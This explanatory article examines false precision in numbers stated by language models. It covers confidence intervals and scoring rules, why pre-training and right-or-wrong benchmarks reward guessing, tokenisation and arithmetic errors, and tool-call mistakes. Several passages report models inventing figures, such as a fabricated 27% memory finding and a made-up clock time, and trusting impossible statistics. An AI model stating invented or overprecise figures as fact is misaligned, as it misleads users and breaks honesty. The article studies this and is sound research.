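# False precision in numbers stated by language models, and training models to match precision to evidence

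## What the digits of a number claim

False precision is the practice of stating a number more exactly than the evidence behind it allows. People have long done this in research papers and advertising, and large language models do it too. It matters partly because readers tend to find more precise numbers more credible.

### Three successes in eleven

Suppose a doctor tries a treatment on 11 patients and 3 recover. The doctor could report a recovery rate of 27.27%, which is accurate for those 11 people. But most people who ask for a recovery rate want to know how future patients will do, and 11 cases provide little evidence about that.

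Statisticians express how thin with a confidence interval. Edwin Wilson published one for proportions in 1927, and NIST's *Confidence intervals*, a handbook page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the formula. With $\hat p$ for the observed share, $n$ for the number of trials and $z = 1.96$ for a 95% interval, the two limits are

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

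For 3 of 11, the first two terms in the numerator are 0.2727 and 0.1746, the term after the ± sign is 0.3159, and the denominator is 1.3492. The limits are 0.097 and 0.566, so the interval runs from about 10% to 57%. The "95%" describes the method. If many doctors ran the same trial and each computed an interval this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

The more common textbook formula, $\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, gives 1% to 54% here, and for 1 recovery in 11 its lower limit would be minus 8%. NIST treats impossible limits as a mark of an inferior method. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) found that the textbook interval contains the true value at an erratic rate, and recommends Wilson's interval or the closely related Jeffreys interval for small samples. A third method, based on exact binomial probabilities,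 gives 6% to 61%. Reasonable methods differ by several points, so the decimals of the interval can be ignored too.

The digits in "27.27" give almost no information about the treatment. Those after the decimal point come from dividing 3 by 11. Eleven patients allow only twelve possible results, about nine percentage points apart, so one more recovery would have given 36.36% and one fewer 18.18%. *Statistical fallacies in orthopedic research* gives a starker example with five patients, where response rates of 40% and 60% differ by one person. The interval includes rates from the tens to the fifties, so the data don't support the 7 before the point, and even the leading 2 is doubtful. The decimals let a reader work back to 3 out of 11, but writing "3 of 11" gives the fraction directly. *Missing the point* (Barnett, 2018) examined 23 journals and found that only two gave authors a specific rule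 on decimal places. Both told them to use none for samples under 100.

### Accuracy, precision and the implied interval

A stated number's accuracy is how close it is to the truth, and its precision is how narrow a range of values it specifies. If the true recovery rate is 31%, "44.72%" is more precise than "about 30%" but much less accurate.

"Precision" can also mean how closely repeated measurements agree. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilograms too high is precise in this sense. Getting the same figure from a language model five times may likewise show only that the model is repeatable, although asking again feels like a check. *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) put 258 published psychology experiments to 50 models and found that a model's repeated answers vary less than the answers of different people. The spread for Claude Opus was about 10% of the human spread, and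 for GPT-5.2 about 72%.

Significant figures are the digits of a number that carry reliable information about the quantity. Leading zeros do not count, so 0.056 metres has two significant figures, the same as 56 millimetres. Trailing zeros are ambiguous, so a distance of 1,500 metres could have two, three or four. Decimal places count only the digits after the decimal point, so a rule that fixes their number gives inconsistent precision when the unit changes. Cole (2015), in *Too many digits*, compares two papers on birth weight, one reporting 3465.31 grams and the other 3.05 kilograms. Both use two decimal places, but the first number has six significant figures and the second has three.

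A calculation cannot add information its inputs lack. A speedometer reading of 60 miles per hour, accurate to the nearest mile per hour, converts to 96.56064 kilometres per hour on a calculator, but should be reported as 97. Cole recommends keeping full precision in every intermediate step and rounding only at the end. He would then round an odds ratio of 22.68, with an interval of 7.51 to 73.67, to 23 (8 to 70).

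When a writer gives no margin of error, the scientific convention is to assume half a unit of the last digit on either side. The resulting range is called the implied interval. For "27.3%", it is 27.25% to 27.35%. The table compares the implied intervals for the doctor's result with the evidence. The third column assumes that every rate from 0% to 100% was equally likely before the trial, and the last column assumes a true rate near 27%.

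| Written as | Implied interval | Chance that the true rate lies there, given 3 of 11 | Trials needed for a 95% interval that narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, to the nearest ten | 25% to 35% | about 30% | about 300 |
| 27% | 26.5% to 27.5% | about 3% | about 30,000 |
| 27.3% | 27.25% to 27.35% | about 0.3% | about 3 million |
| 27.27% | 27.265% to 27.275% | about 0.03% | about 300 million |

Each further digit needs a hundred times as many trials, because the width of the interval shrinks with the square root of the number of trials. Even "27%" is too precise by this standard after 11 patients, so the count or the interval must be reported with it.

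Rounding can also destroy information. Barnett cites a study of 41,727 funding applications that gave the share of female applicants as 20%. That leaves the number of women anywhere between 8,137 and 8,554, when the data would have supported a much finer statement. Still, excess is the commoner error. Among 43,119 percentages in the abstracts of medical and scientific papers from 2017, he found too many decimal places in 33% and too few in 12%, judged by Cole's guidelines. (He adds that this probably overstates the problem, since some departures from the guidelines are sensible.)

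### Round numbers

Ordinary readers seem to follow a looser convention instead of computing half-units. A road sign near Zurich airport warns drivers of a stop sign 103 metres ahead, and Krifka, in *Approximate Interpretations of Number Words*, asks why visitors find this comical when "100 metres" would pass unnoticed. He argues that listeners consider what else the speaker could have said. Someone who meant "roughly 38" would have said "forty", which is shorter and serves as well, so someone who says "thirty-eight" presumably means 38 exactly. "Forty" could mean 40 or anything nearby, and the listener leans towards the loose reading because it covers more of the possible values. Which numbers count as round depends on the scale. For example, 24 hours is a round figure but 23 hours is not.

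Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* that calling 52 "50" is usually acceptable, while calling 50 "52" can mislead. Speakers also round to avoid committing themselves when they do not know the exact value. *Large-scale patterns of number use in spoken and written English* gives the example of a crowd of "a thousand people".

Katzir and Ariel (2026) dispute the claim that people read round numbers as approximate. In the four experiments reported in *Don’t overthink! Round number expressions are interpreted sharp*, participants recognised that speakers may use round numbers loosely but still interpreted them as exact. Both sides agree that people take unround numbers as exact by default, so the objection to 27.27% holds either way. But if Katzir and Ariel are right, rounding to 30% does not by itself tell readers that the figure is uncertain, and the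 writer needs to add "about" or give the range.

Language models do not reliably follow the convention when reading numbers. *Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models* (Tsvilodub, Fränken and colleagues, 2025) tested three older models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) on short dialogues about the price of a kettle, a watch or a laptop. People tended slightly to read unround prices as exact, while the models tended strongly to read round prices as exact, which is the opposite of the convention.

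Newer models can still interpret numbers very literally. Wu and colleagues describe an item in which a man says that his new laptop cost $51. People, who know what laptops cost, gave only about 19% of their probability to $51 and spread the rest over prices such as $500 and $1,000. Gemini 3.1 Pro put 100% on $51 in every run, and GPT-5.2 put about 80% on it on average. Claude Opus 4.7 put 90% or more on it in five of ten runs and rated every price the same in the other five. The researchers picked this item because the disagreement was so stark, so it doesn't show how often models make such readings. Neither study tested how models write numbers, but a model that misses the convention when reading is unlikely to follow it when writing.

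### Three ways for a figure to be wrong

The doctor's 27.27% is at least correct arithmetic on the right group of patients. Figures from language models can have worse faults, and it is useful to distinguish three kinds of fault because each needs a different fix.

An invented figure has no source, memory or calculation behind it. A model asked what share of lighthouse keepers are left-handed might answer 12.4%, although nobody has counted. Ulmer and colleagues describe a March 2025 test that shows the same readiness to answer. The *Columbia Journalism Review* gave chatbots snippets of news articles and asked for details such as the date, headline and publisher. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, hedged in 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer.

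A miscomputed figure results from correct inputs and wrong arithmetic. One abstract in Barnett's sample reports 263 cases out of 8,313, which is 3.16%. A model that is given both numbers and writes 3.61% has miscomputed the percentage.

A correct figure can also be attached to the wrong denominator (the group, quantity or exposure time that a percentage is taken over) or the wrong period. *Statistical fallacies in orthopedic research* describes a hypothetical survey of 200 people in which 84 prefer surgery, 60 prefer medical treatment and 56 have no preference. A report that "42% prefer surgery" is true, but a reader who isn't told about the undecided will conclude that 58% prefer medical treatment. Among the 144 people who had a preference, 58% preferred *surgery*. Reporting a 2% risk per year as a 2% risk over ten years gets the period wrong.

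Rounding doesn't fix a number that is invented or wrong. If a model invents a statistic about 12.4% of lighthouse keepers, rounding it to 12% leaves it just as invented. An incorrect answer of 3.61% rounds to 4%, when the correct answer rounds to 3%.

### Calibration and scoring

To match digits to evidence, a model needs a rough estimate of how likely it is to be right. The basic check on that estimate is calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and how often the statements are right. If a calibrated model gives a confidence of 0.45 to each of 100 answers, about 45 of them should be correct. Calibration alone is a weak requirement, though. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help people decide which days to take an umbrella.

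A proper scoring rule asks for more. It is a way of scoring forecasts under which reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score. The best-known example is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier: the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome coded 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. Take a forecaster who believes that rain has a 70% chance. Stating 0.7 earns 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry, for an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Stating 0.9 would earn 0.01 or 0.81, an expected 0.25, and claiming certainty would bring that to 0.30. In general, someone who believes $p$ and states $q$ expects

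$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

The first term on the right does not depend on the forecaster's report. The second is the penalty for misreporting, which is zero only when $q = p$.

Other scoring rules that look just as reasonable can fail this test. If the penalty is the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, rather than the squared difference, the same forecaster expects a penalty of 0.42 for reporting an honest 0.7 but only 0.30 for claiming certainty, so the rule rewards overclaiming.

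Surplus digits in a probability barely affect the Brier score. Stating 0.73 on a belief of 0.70 raises the expected score by only 0.0009. But surplus digits in a quantity can make the score much worse if the speaker is confident in them. Someone fully confident that the recovery rate lies between 27.265% and 27.275%, when the chance of that is about 1 in 3,000, should expect a score close to 1, the worst possible. Being 95% confident of "10% to 57%", and right that often, gives an expected score of about 0.05. Since "0% to 100%" would score even better, scores designed for intervals also penalize width.

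### How a language model produces a number

A language model writes one token (a word, a piece of a word or a few digits) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token from the text so far. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, appends it and runs the model again, so "27.27" is produced in pieces. Many current models write out their working or call a calculator before they answer, and the result becomes part of the text they continue from. The probabilities come from training. In pre-training, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust its internal numbers to raise the probability of each token that actually came next. The usual penalty, minus the logarithm of that probability, is a proper scoring rule, but it scores the prediction of text. It is lower when the model gives a high probability to a decimal where writers put one, whether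 or not those writers had measured anything. In later training, people compare whole answers or a program checks them, and developers adjust the model to make the higher-scoring kind more likely. Whether this teaches a model to stop at "about a quarter" depends on what the people or the program reward.

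## How models come to state invented figures

In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude to summarise a paper he and a co-author published in 2018. The summary, from April 2026, included the claim that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The paper contains no such figure. It is a qualitative study in which two community groups wrote poems about environmental change, and it did not look at memory. The summary also gave the wrong year. Illingworth noticed only because he knew the paper. One case can't show how often this happens, and Illingworth says things are much better now in his own use, but it is a convenient example for tracing how a model comes to state an invented figure.

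### The sentence calls for a number

Summaries of research usually state a result, and results usually come with numbers. In ordinary prose, a figure usually follows words like "poetry boosts memory by", so a model that has learned to continue prose gives most of its probability to figures there, whether or not the paper being summarized reports one.

Models have also invented details when researchers used them to extract data from published studies. *Data extraction methods for systematic review (semi)automation*, a regularly updated review, reports that models tuned on randomised trials supplied details typical of a trial even when the input was another type of study. Models without such tuning made up participant numbers. The review covers publications up to 2024, so these models are old.

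*The Polite Liar* (2025) gives a shorter example. In October 2024 a user asked a commercial model for the time in Tokyo. The model had no access to a clock but answered 3:47 PM, then withdrew the answer when the user pointed this out. A day has 1,440 minutes, so a blind guess at the minute is right about once in 1,440 tries, while "it is afternoon" would be right about a quarter of the time. But people state clock times to the minute, and the answer followed that format.

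### One value out of many

Nobody recorded the model's token probabilities at the point where the figure went into Illingworth's summary, so take some made-up ones. Suppose that "2" has probability 0.7 as the first digit and that, once "2" is in the text, "7" has probability 0.2 as the second. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its parts, each one given the text before it:

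$$P(\text{27\%}) = P(\text{2}) \times P(\text{7} \mid \text{2}) = 0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.14$$

If the percent sign is certain to follow the number, the model would write "27%" with probability 0.14, or about one time in seven. It would write another figure in the twenties with probability 0.56 and a figure outside the twenties with probability 0.3. The reader can't see these probabilities, because "27%" looks the same whether its probability was 0.14 or 0.99.

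Adding a decimal place makes the mismatch worse. If all ten digits are equally likely after the point, "27.3%" has a probability of 0.014. Some models store two or three digits as a single token and would produce "27" in one step, but the result is the same.

Repeating the question reveals the range of figures the model might give only if the software picks tokens at random, weighted by their probability. If it always picks the most likely token, and "7" is the most likely second digit with a probability of 0.14, the model will print "27%" every time. Either way, the figure becomes part of the text the model continues from, and the next sentence may well explain why a 27% improvement matters.

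In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) report invented answers that varied between attempts and between models. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts in May 2025 produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. They also asked three models about his dissertation, which dates from 2001. GPT-4o put it in 2002, DeepSeek-R1 in 2005 and Llama 4 Scout in 2007. Each of these answers would look like a fact to someone who hadn't seen the others.

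The 0.14 is the chance that the model writes "27%", which may differ from the chance that 27% is right. For Illingworth's paper, the chance that 27% was right was zero. The two probabilities tend to be closer in a model that has only been pre-trained. Kalai and colleagues reproduce a chart from OpenAI showing that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its success rate closely before reinforcement learning and less well afterwards.

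### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues (three of the four authors were at OpenAI) also offer a general explanation of such errors. They published a revised version of their paper in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). The explanation starts from the claim that pre-training produces falsehoods even if every statement in the training text is true.

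Birthdays are a clear example because they follow no pattern. Einstein's appears in many documents, so a model can learn it. A private person's may appear once, in an obituary, or not at all. A result from Alan Turing gives a way to estimate how much is missing. The share of observations that have occurred exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next observation will be something new. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training text appear only once, then about 20% of the birthday statements in further text of the same kind will be about people whose birthdays weren't in the training text.

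Pre-training pushes a model to imitate its training text, which includes giving birthdays about as often as that text does. For a person it has never seen, the model can only spread its probability over the calendar, and 364 of the 365 dates are wrong. So it should get about 20% of birthdays wrong, or more. The theorem behind this says that, with a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{error rate} \ge s - \frac{2}{364} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

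where $s$ is the share of one-offs, $N$ is the number of training examples and $\delta$ measures how badly calibrated the model is. The correction terms matter when the data are small. For a well-calibrated model and a 20% share of one-offs, the guaranteed minimum is about 18% with 100 million examples but only about 8% with a million.

The paper derives this from a more general link between writing statements and judging them. Any language model can be used to judge statements by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above some threshold, and invalid otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model's error rate in writing is at least about twice its error rate in judging, when half of the test statements are true and half are random errors. If there is no way to tell true birthdays from false ones, half of the model's judgments will be wrong. Its error rate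 in writing is then about 100%, so nearly every birthday it writes in such cases will be wrong.

The formula does not force errors on a model whose $\delta$ is large. For example, a model that answers every question with "I don't know" never states a falsehood, but its $\delta$ is large because it imitates its training text badly. This is why OpenAI's *why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary of the work, rejects the claim that such errors are inevitable. The bound applies to models that imitate text well, and developers can later train a model to imitate its training text less closely.

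The theorem applies only partly to invented statistics. It assumes that every possible answer is equally likely, but the share of lighthouse keepers who are left-handed is presumably close to the share in the general population, so a model that has learned the general figure can guess something close. The theory also counts a near miss as an error like any other, whereas the size of the miss matters a lot for false precision. A model with good grounds for "roughly a tenth" still has none for 12.4%. Invented references are also hard to explain this way, because models have often made up references to books and papers even though these tend to appear many times in training text. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is a less reliable store of titles than a database.

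### Why guessing pays

The training stages after pre-training should remove many of these errors, but Kalai and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual tests of language models work against this. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine mark each answer right or wrong and give nothing for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may give a little credit. Under right-or-wrong marking, a model that writes "27%" with a 0.14 chance of being right scores 0.14 points on average, while admitting ignorance scores zero, so guessing is the better strategy whenever the chance of being right is above zero. Kalai and colleagues compare models to students who write "September 30" in an exam when all they know is "Sometime in autumn".

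The paper's example of the effect comes from SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly all of them and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors, yet o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy. Developers use such scores to choose between training data, methods and versions of a model, so the model they release can end up prone to guessing. This last step is a plausible argument from incentives, but the paper does not trace any particular model's guessing to a benchmark.

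The remedy that they propose is an old one from school exams, a penalty for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $L$ points. Someone with a chance $p$ of being right expects $p - (1-p)L$ from answering, which is positive only when $p$ is greater than $L/(1+L)$. So an examiner who wants answers only from people who are more than $t$ sure should set

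$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

The penalties are 1, 3 and 9 for thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. (The 2025 version mistakenly gives the second penalty as 2.) The table applies these penalties to the made-up probabilities from earlier, assuming that these probabilities are also the chances of being right and that the examiner accepts a range as a correct answer.

| Answer | Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
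|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "27%" | 0.14 | 0.14 | −0.72 | −2.44 | −7.60 |
| "In the twenties" | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.40 | −0.20 | −2.00 |
| "I don't know" | n/a | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Even the mildest penalty makes "27%" a bad bet. "In the twenties" is worth saying until the examiner demands more than 70% certainty.

Kalai and colleagues want the question to state the penalty for a wrong answer, so that the model can adjust to it. In the 2026 version of their paper, they tried this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tried a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the answers inconsistent. When the question did not mention scoring, GPT-5 got 49% right and, judging by its scores, about 44% wrong. The safeguard cut wrong answers to about 14%, but it also cut right answers to 42%, so a developer who ranks models by accuracy would reject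 the safeguard.

Stating a penalty of 1 in the question raised GPT-5's score under that penalty from 0.05 to 0.18, and adding the safeguard raised it to 0.30. All four models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. Without the safeguard, they all scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so each would have done better by never answering. These penalties were used in testing, but developers can also build them into training rewards, which raises other difficulties.

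### Where the extra digits come from

None of this explains why models guess with more digits than they need. Right-or-wrong grading favours "September 30" over "autumn" when a question asks for a day, because only a day scores. But a question about a percentage rarely demands a decimal. Guessing "27.3%" instead of "27%" makes an exact match about ten times less likely, which a strict grader would punish and a lenient one would ignore. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not distinguish between large and small errors or between degrees of uncertainty.

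Imitation is the more likely cause. A third of the percentages in the research abstracts that Barnett checked had unnecessary decimal places, and a model trained on such text would learn to write them too. This is an inference from how pre-training works, and confirming it would require a controlled training run.

There is some evidence that imitation affects which digits a model writes. In many natural collections of numbers, such as populations or financial records, more numbers begin with small digits than with large ones. Benford's law gives the share that begin with the digit $d$ as $\log_{10}(1 + 1/d)$, which is about 30% for 1 and under 5% for 9. In *Benford's Curse*, Shao, Lu and Yang (2025) found a similar skew in Olmo-mix-1124, a 22.4-terabyte collection of training text. They then built seven sets of arithmetic and number-sequence problems, each with over 1,000 questions, and balanced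 the correct answers so that every digit from 0 to 9 appeared equally often. An unbiased model should therefore write each digit about 10% of the time.

The six open models tested, all fairly small (7 to 9 billion parameters), wrote too many low digits. In Mistral-7B's answers, the digit 1 often made up more than 12% of the total, a modest excess, while 8 and 9 fell well short of their share. The skew was much stronger, and close to Benford's law, at the first digit where a wrong answer differed from the correct one. So the bias toward low digits seems to matter most when the calculation has already gone wrong.

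To test whether the preference causes errors, Shao and colleagues identified the units in four of the models that most strongly favour the digit 1. They switched off the top 0.01% of these whenever the model was writing a digit. The digit 1 became rarer in every case. Its share fell from 21.6% to 10.7% for Mistral-7B on problems about integer roots, but only from 11.04% to 10.98% for Gemma2-9B on linear equations. Depending on the model and the task, between 0.2% and 5% of all answers changed from wrong to right.

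The researchers call this causal evidence in the abstract, which is fair for one part of the claim. Switching off the units reduced the number of 1s, so the units do help to produce them. The evidence that they cause mistakes is weaker, because overall accuracy changed by only −1.4 to +1.3 points. For Qwen2.5-7B on integer roots, 4.96% of answers became right but accuracy fell by 0.8 points, so about 5.8% of answers became wrong. Almost any disturbance to a model will make some wrong answers right and some right answers wrong. The evidence for the title's claim that the skew comes from the training text is only a correlation, though a strong one (0.949), between the units' digit preferences and the digit frequencies in the text. The researchers write in the limitations section that they "do not claim a causal relationship" there.

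The model could also have calculated the answer to every problem in the test, so its wrong answers were errors in calculation rather than inventions. Invented survey results may start with 1 or 2 too often for the same reason, but Shao and colleagues did not test that, and their results don't bear on how many digits a model writes.

### Whether feedback favours figures

Training on human feedback may also lead models to state more digits than the evidence supports. Developers often train a second model (a reward model) to predict people's ratings, then use its scores to guide training. If raters take an exact figure as a sign of care, this process will produce more exact figures, whether or not evidence supports them. Illingworth writes that a number like 27% is "the kind of detail that makes a sentence feel checked". Researchers could test this idea by showing raters the same answer with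 "27.3%" in one version and "about a quarter" in the other. The three closest studies did not run this test, and their evidence is thin and mixed.

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) comes nearest to measuring whether human raters favour answers with figures. It reanalysed 29,347 ratings that 1,396 people gave to answers from 21 models in late 2023. The number of numerals and capitalised words per 100 words had almost no association with how factual and informative people found the answers they chose (0.01 on a standardised scale, compared with 0.09 for answer length). This is evidence against a strong general preference for figures, but it isn't decisive, because the measure combines numbers with names and doesn't distinguish "27.3%" from "27%".

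The same data do show a reason for models to avoid admitting ignorance. Chen and colleagues compared ratings of answers to the same prompt on a 100-point scale. A typical increase in refusals and disclaimers went with a rating about 2 points lower, and a typical increase in length went with one almost 6 points higher. Words of caution made practically no difference, which suggests that a model could say "roughly" without lowering its rating much. These are correlations in ratings of old models, though, and most of the answers were short.

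Reward models may even lean towards vague answers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models, and language models acting as judges, favoured vague answers more than people did. Vagueness in that study means a general lack of specifics, which is not the same as rounding a number. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that reward models simply favour specific detail.

The best evidence that models favor precise statistics comes from a test of how they use statistics they read. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a quantity, and asked for a single estimate. One source described a sound method, and the researchers varied the statistics that came with it. Some versions included impossible statistics, such as a 95% confidence interval only 0.06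 percentage points wide from a sample of 2,400. (A valid interval would be more than 50 times wider.) Adding valid statistics to the description of the method increased the source's influence on the estimate, and adding impossible ones increased it by about 74% as much. Yet when the researchers showed the models that interval on its own and asked for a statistical review, each of the six identified the flaw at least 95% of the time.

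However, most of the source's credibility came from the description of its method. Even when the source gave no statistics, the models picked it as the one they would rely on most in 62% to 98% of cases. Adding impossible statistics raised that share by 16 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 14 for a Qwen model, barely changed it for three others, and lowered it by 13 points for Claude Opus 4.5. Pradhan and Goley did not test reward models directly, but they report that the post-training pipelines they examined strengthened the models' tendency to trust text that sounds methodical, without teaching them to check the numbers in it. A developer who uses models like these to grade answers could therefore reward statistics that nobody has checked.

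## Arithmetic inside the model and with tools

Models also get figures wrong when they do calculate. They either predict the digits of an answer as they would any other text, or write a program for other software to run. The program nearly always gets the arithmetic right, but it can contain the wrong formula or inputs, and it may print eight digits when the inputs support two.

### Numbers as tokens

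Developers usually build a model's list of tokens with byte-pair encoding, which starts from small pieces of text and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair. This suits words, but it splits numbers by how common their parts are and ignores place value. Ni (2026), in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, gives the example of 12345, which may be a single token, while 12346 becomes "123" and "46". The same "46" could mean forty-six in one number and 46,000 in another, so the model has to infer its value from its position. Some developers avoid this problem by splitting numbers into fixed three-digit pieces, as in Llama 3, or into single digits, as in Google's Gemma.

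Ni attributes a well-known mistake, the claim that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, to tokenisation. After the decimal point the tokens are "11" and "9", and 11 is larger than 9. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Ni found that Claude Opus 4.6 could accurately compare much longer decimals than GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3, but the three models differ in their training as well as their tokenisation. Models could also learn the mistake from training text, because 9.11 comes after 9.9 in software versions and book sections.

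Addition is also difficult for a model because it writes the answer from left to right, whereas people add from the right and know each carry before they reach the next column. For example, 456 + 343 is 799 but 456 + 344 is 800, so changing the last digit in the question can change the first digit of the answer. To write that first digit reliably, the model has to compute every carry in advance.

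### Inside the model

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59 in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They found two parallel paths. One combined rough values, such as about 40 and about 60, to get a sum near 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to get a sum ending in 5, and combining the two results gives 95.

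Shortcuts like these could produce answers with the right size and the wrong digits. For example, 4,827 × 6,391 is 30,849,357. Multiplying rough values gives about 31 million, and the last digits, 7 and 1, give a final 7. The digits in between depend on sixteen products of single digits and all their carries. A model that had only the two shortcuts might write 30,712,647. This is within half a percent of the correct answer, but five of its eight digits are wrong, and a reader can't tell which five from the number alone.

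This pattern is not universal. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) tested Gemma 2 2B, a very small model, on sums of three-digit numbers and found that most of its errors were in the *first* digit. A missed carry would cause such an error, for example by turning 800 into 700.

They mainly wanted to know whether the model's internal state shows that an answer is wrong. They recorded the model's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to the next token) at the equals sign, just before the answer, and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read digits from them. In the last few layers, the probes recovered the first digit of the model's answer about 92% of the time. They recovered the first digit of the correct answer about as often, even though the researchers had chosen the sums so that the model got half of them wrong.

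Sun and colleagues tested whether the probes were doing the addition themselves by training probes on an early layer to read the two numbers being added. These probes succeeded for 88% to 100% of the digits, but probes for the sum worked well only in much deeper layers. If the probes could add, they would have found the sum in the early layer too. The researchers cautiously conclude that the model holds partial, noisy information about the right answer and doesn't always make full use of it when it writes.

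By comparing the two kinds of probe, Sun and colleagues could detect wrong answers with over 90% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Probes trained on bare sums were also about 85% accurate on the steps of word problems. But when the researchers asked the model to redo 178 wrong steps that the detector had flagged, it corrected at most 12% of them. Under most wordings of the request, it did not change the 22 correct steps that the detector had flagged by mistake. Sun and colleagues mostly tested addition on this one small model, so larger models may behave differently.

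### Accuracy without a tool

Ni's survey includes new tests of three frontier models from 2025 and 2026. One test used the Number Cookbook, a set of small tasks such as adding, comparing and rounding numbers in four formats. The table gives the percentage of answers that were exactly right and, for longer numbers, the percentage of digits that were right.

| Model | Shorter numbers, exact | Longer numbers, exact | Longer numbers, digits |
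|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.6 | 40.2 | 65.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.2 | 50.0 | 62.0 |
| Gemini 3, minimal thinking | 92.5 | 63.4 | n/a |
| Gemini 3, high thinking | 86.4 | 85.0 | n/a |

The last column implies that wrong answers were often partly right. If both scores average over the same answers, GPT-5.4's wrong answers on longer numbers had about 42% of their digits right, and Claude's had about 24%. Random digits would match about 10% of the time. The score doesn't show whether the correct digits came at the start, where they would make the answer roughly the right size.

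Written working raised Gemini's score on longer numbers from 63% to 85%, but it also increased token use from 293 to 6,247 per question and lowered the score on shorter numbers. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) tested eight frontier models on nine numerical tasks and likewise found that they needed long chains of reasoning to calculate.

Ni's results warrant some caution. The paper has a single author, and its reference list still contains a reminder to check an entry. Gemini with minimal thinking scored only 26% on grade-school word problems, where GPT-5.4 scored 97%, a gap large enough to suggest a problem with how the answers were formatted or marked. Still, the steep drop on longer numbers fits other evidence.

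Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, measured the difficulty of a multiplication as the total number of digits times the number of non-zero digits. That makes 47 × 36 a 16, and two five-digit numbers without zeros a 100. Across models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Alibaba's Qwen family, accuracy often fell close to zero above 100. The models could read the numbers almost perfectly, so the calculation was the problem. Balter and colleagues suggest a simple approximation for the decline. If a calculation takes $N$ steps and each fails independently with probability $p$, then

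$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-p)^N$$

Long multiplication of two five-digit numbers takes roughly 50 small steps. A model with a 99% chance of getting each step right would reach the correct answer about 61% of the time. With a 95% chance per step, it would do so only about 8% of the time.

Everyday calculations are much easier than this. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 436 textbook problems about the atmosphere. The best, GPT-5.5 with reasoning, solved 97.6% of them by writing code. Models that could code did almost as well without writing any, with differences of about three points or less. But the test accepted any answer within 5% of the correct one. That margin supports one significant figure, or at most two, so a high score doesn't show that the remaining digits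 are right.

### A tool call, step by step

To use a tool, a model writes a request, such as a short Python program, and the software around the model (the harness) runs it and adds the output to the text. The tool does only the calculation. The model still has to call the tool when a calculation is needed, choose a formula and inputs, and copy the result into its answer.

Users often can't tell whether a model used a tool. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) examined real chat logs and found that the model often answered algebra questions without mentioning how it had reached the answer. A few users tried trivial sums, perhaps to see how the model worked, but these are a poor test because a model will get 2 + 2 right with or without a calculator.

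If the model calls a tool, it may supply the wrong input. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) measured how much one such mistake affects the final answer. The experiment used seven older models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3, on simulated tasks such as looking up the weather. After a model wrote its first request, Gurram's program replaced one input with a plausible wrong one, such as Manchester for London. The share of wrong final answers rose from 52% to 75%. In runs where the altered request went through without an error message, the models failed 67% of the tasks they had solved without interference. They could have noticed that the output was for another city and asked again, but they rarely did.

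A panel of three language models compared the answers with a description of each task and put the increase at only 2.5 points. A temperature for Manchester, for example, looks as believable as one for London.

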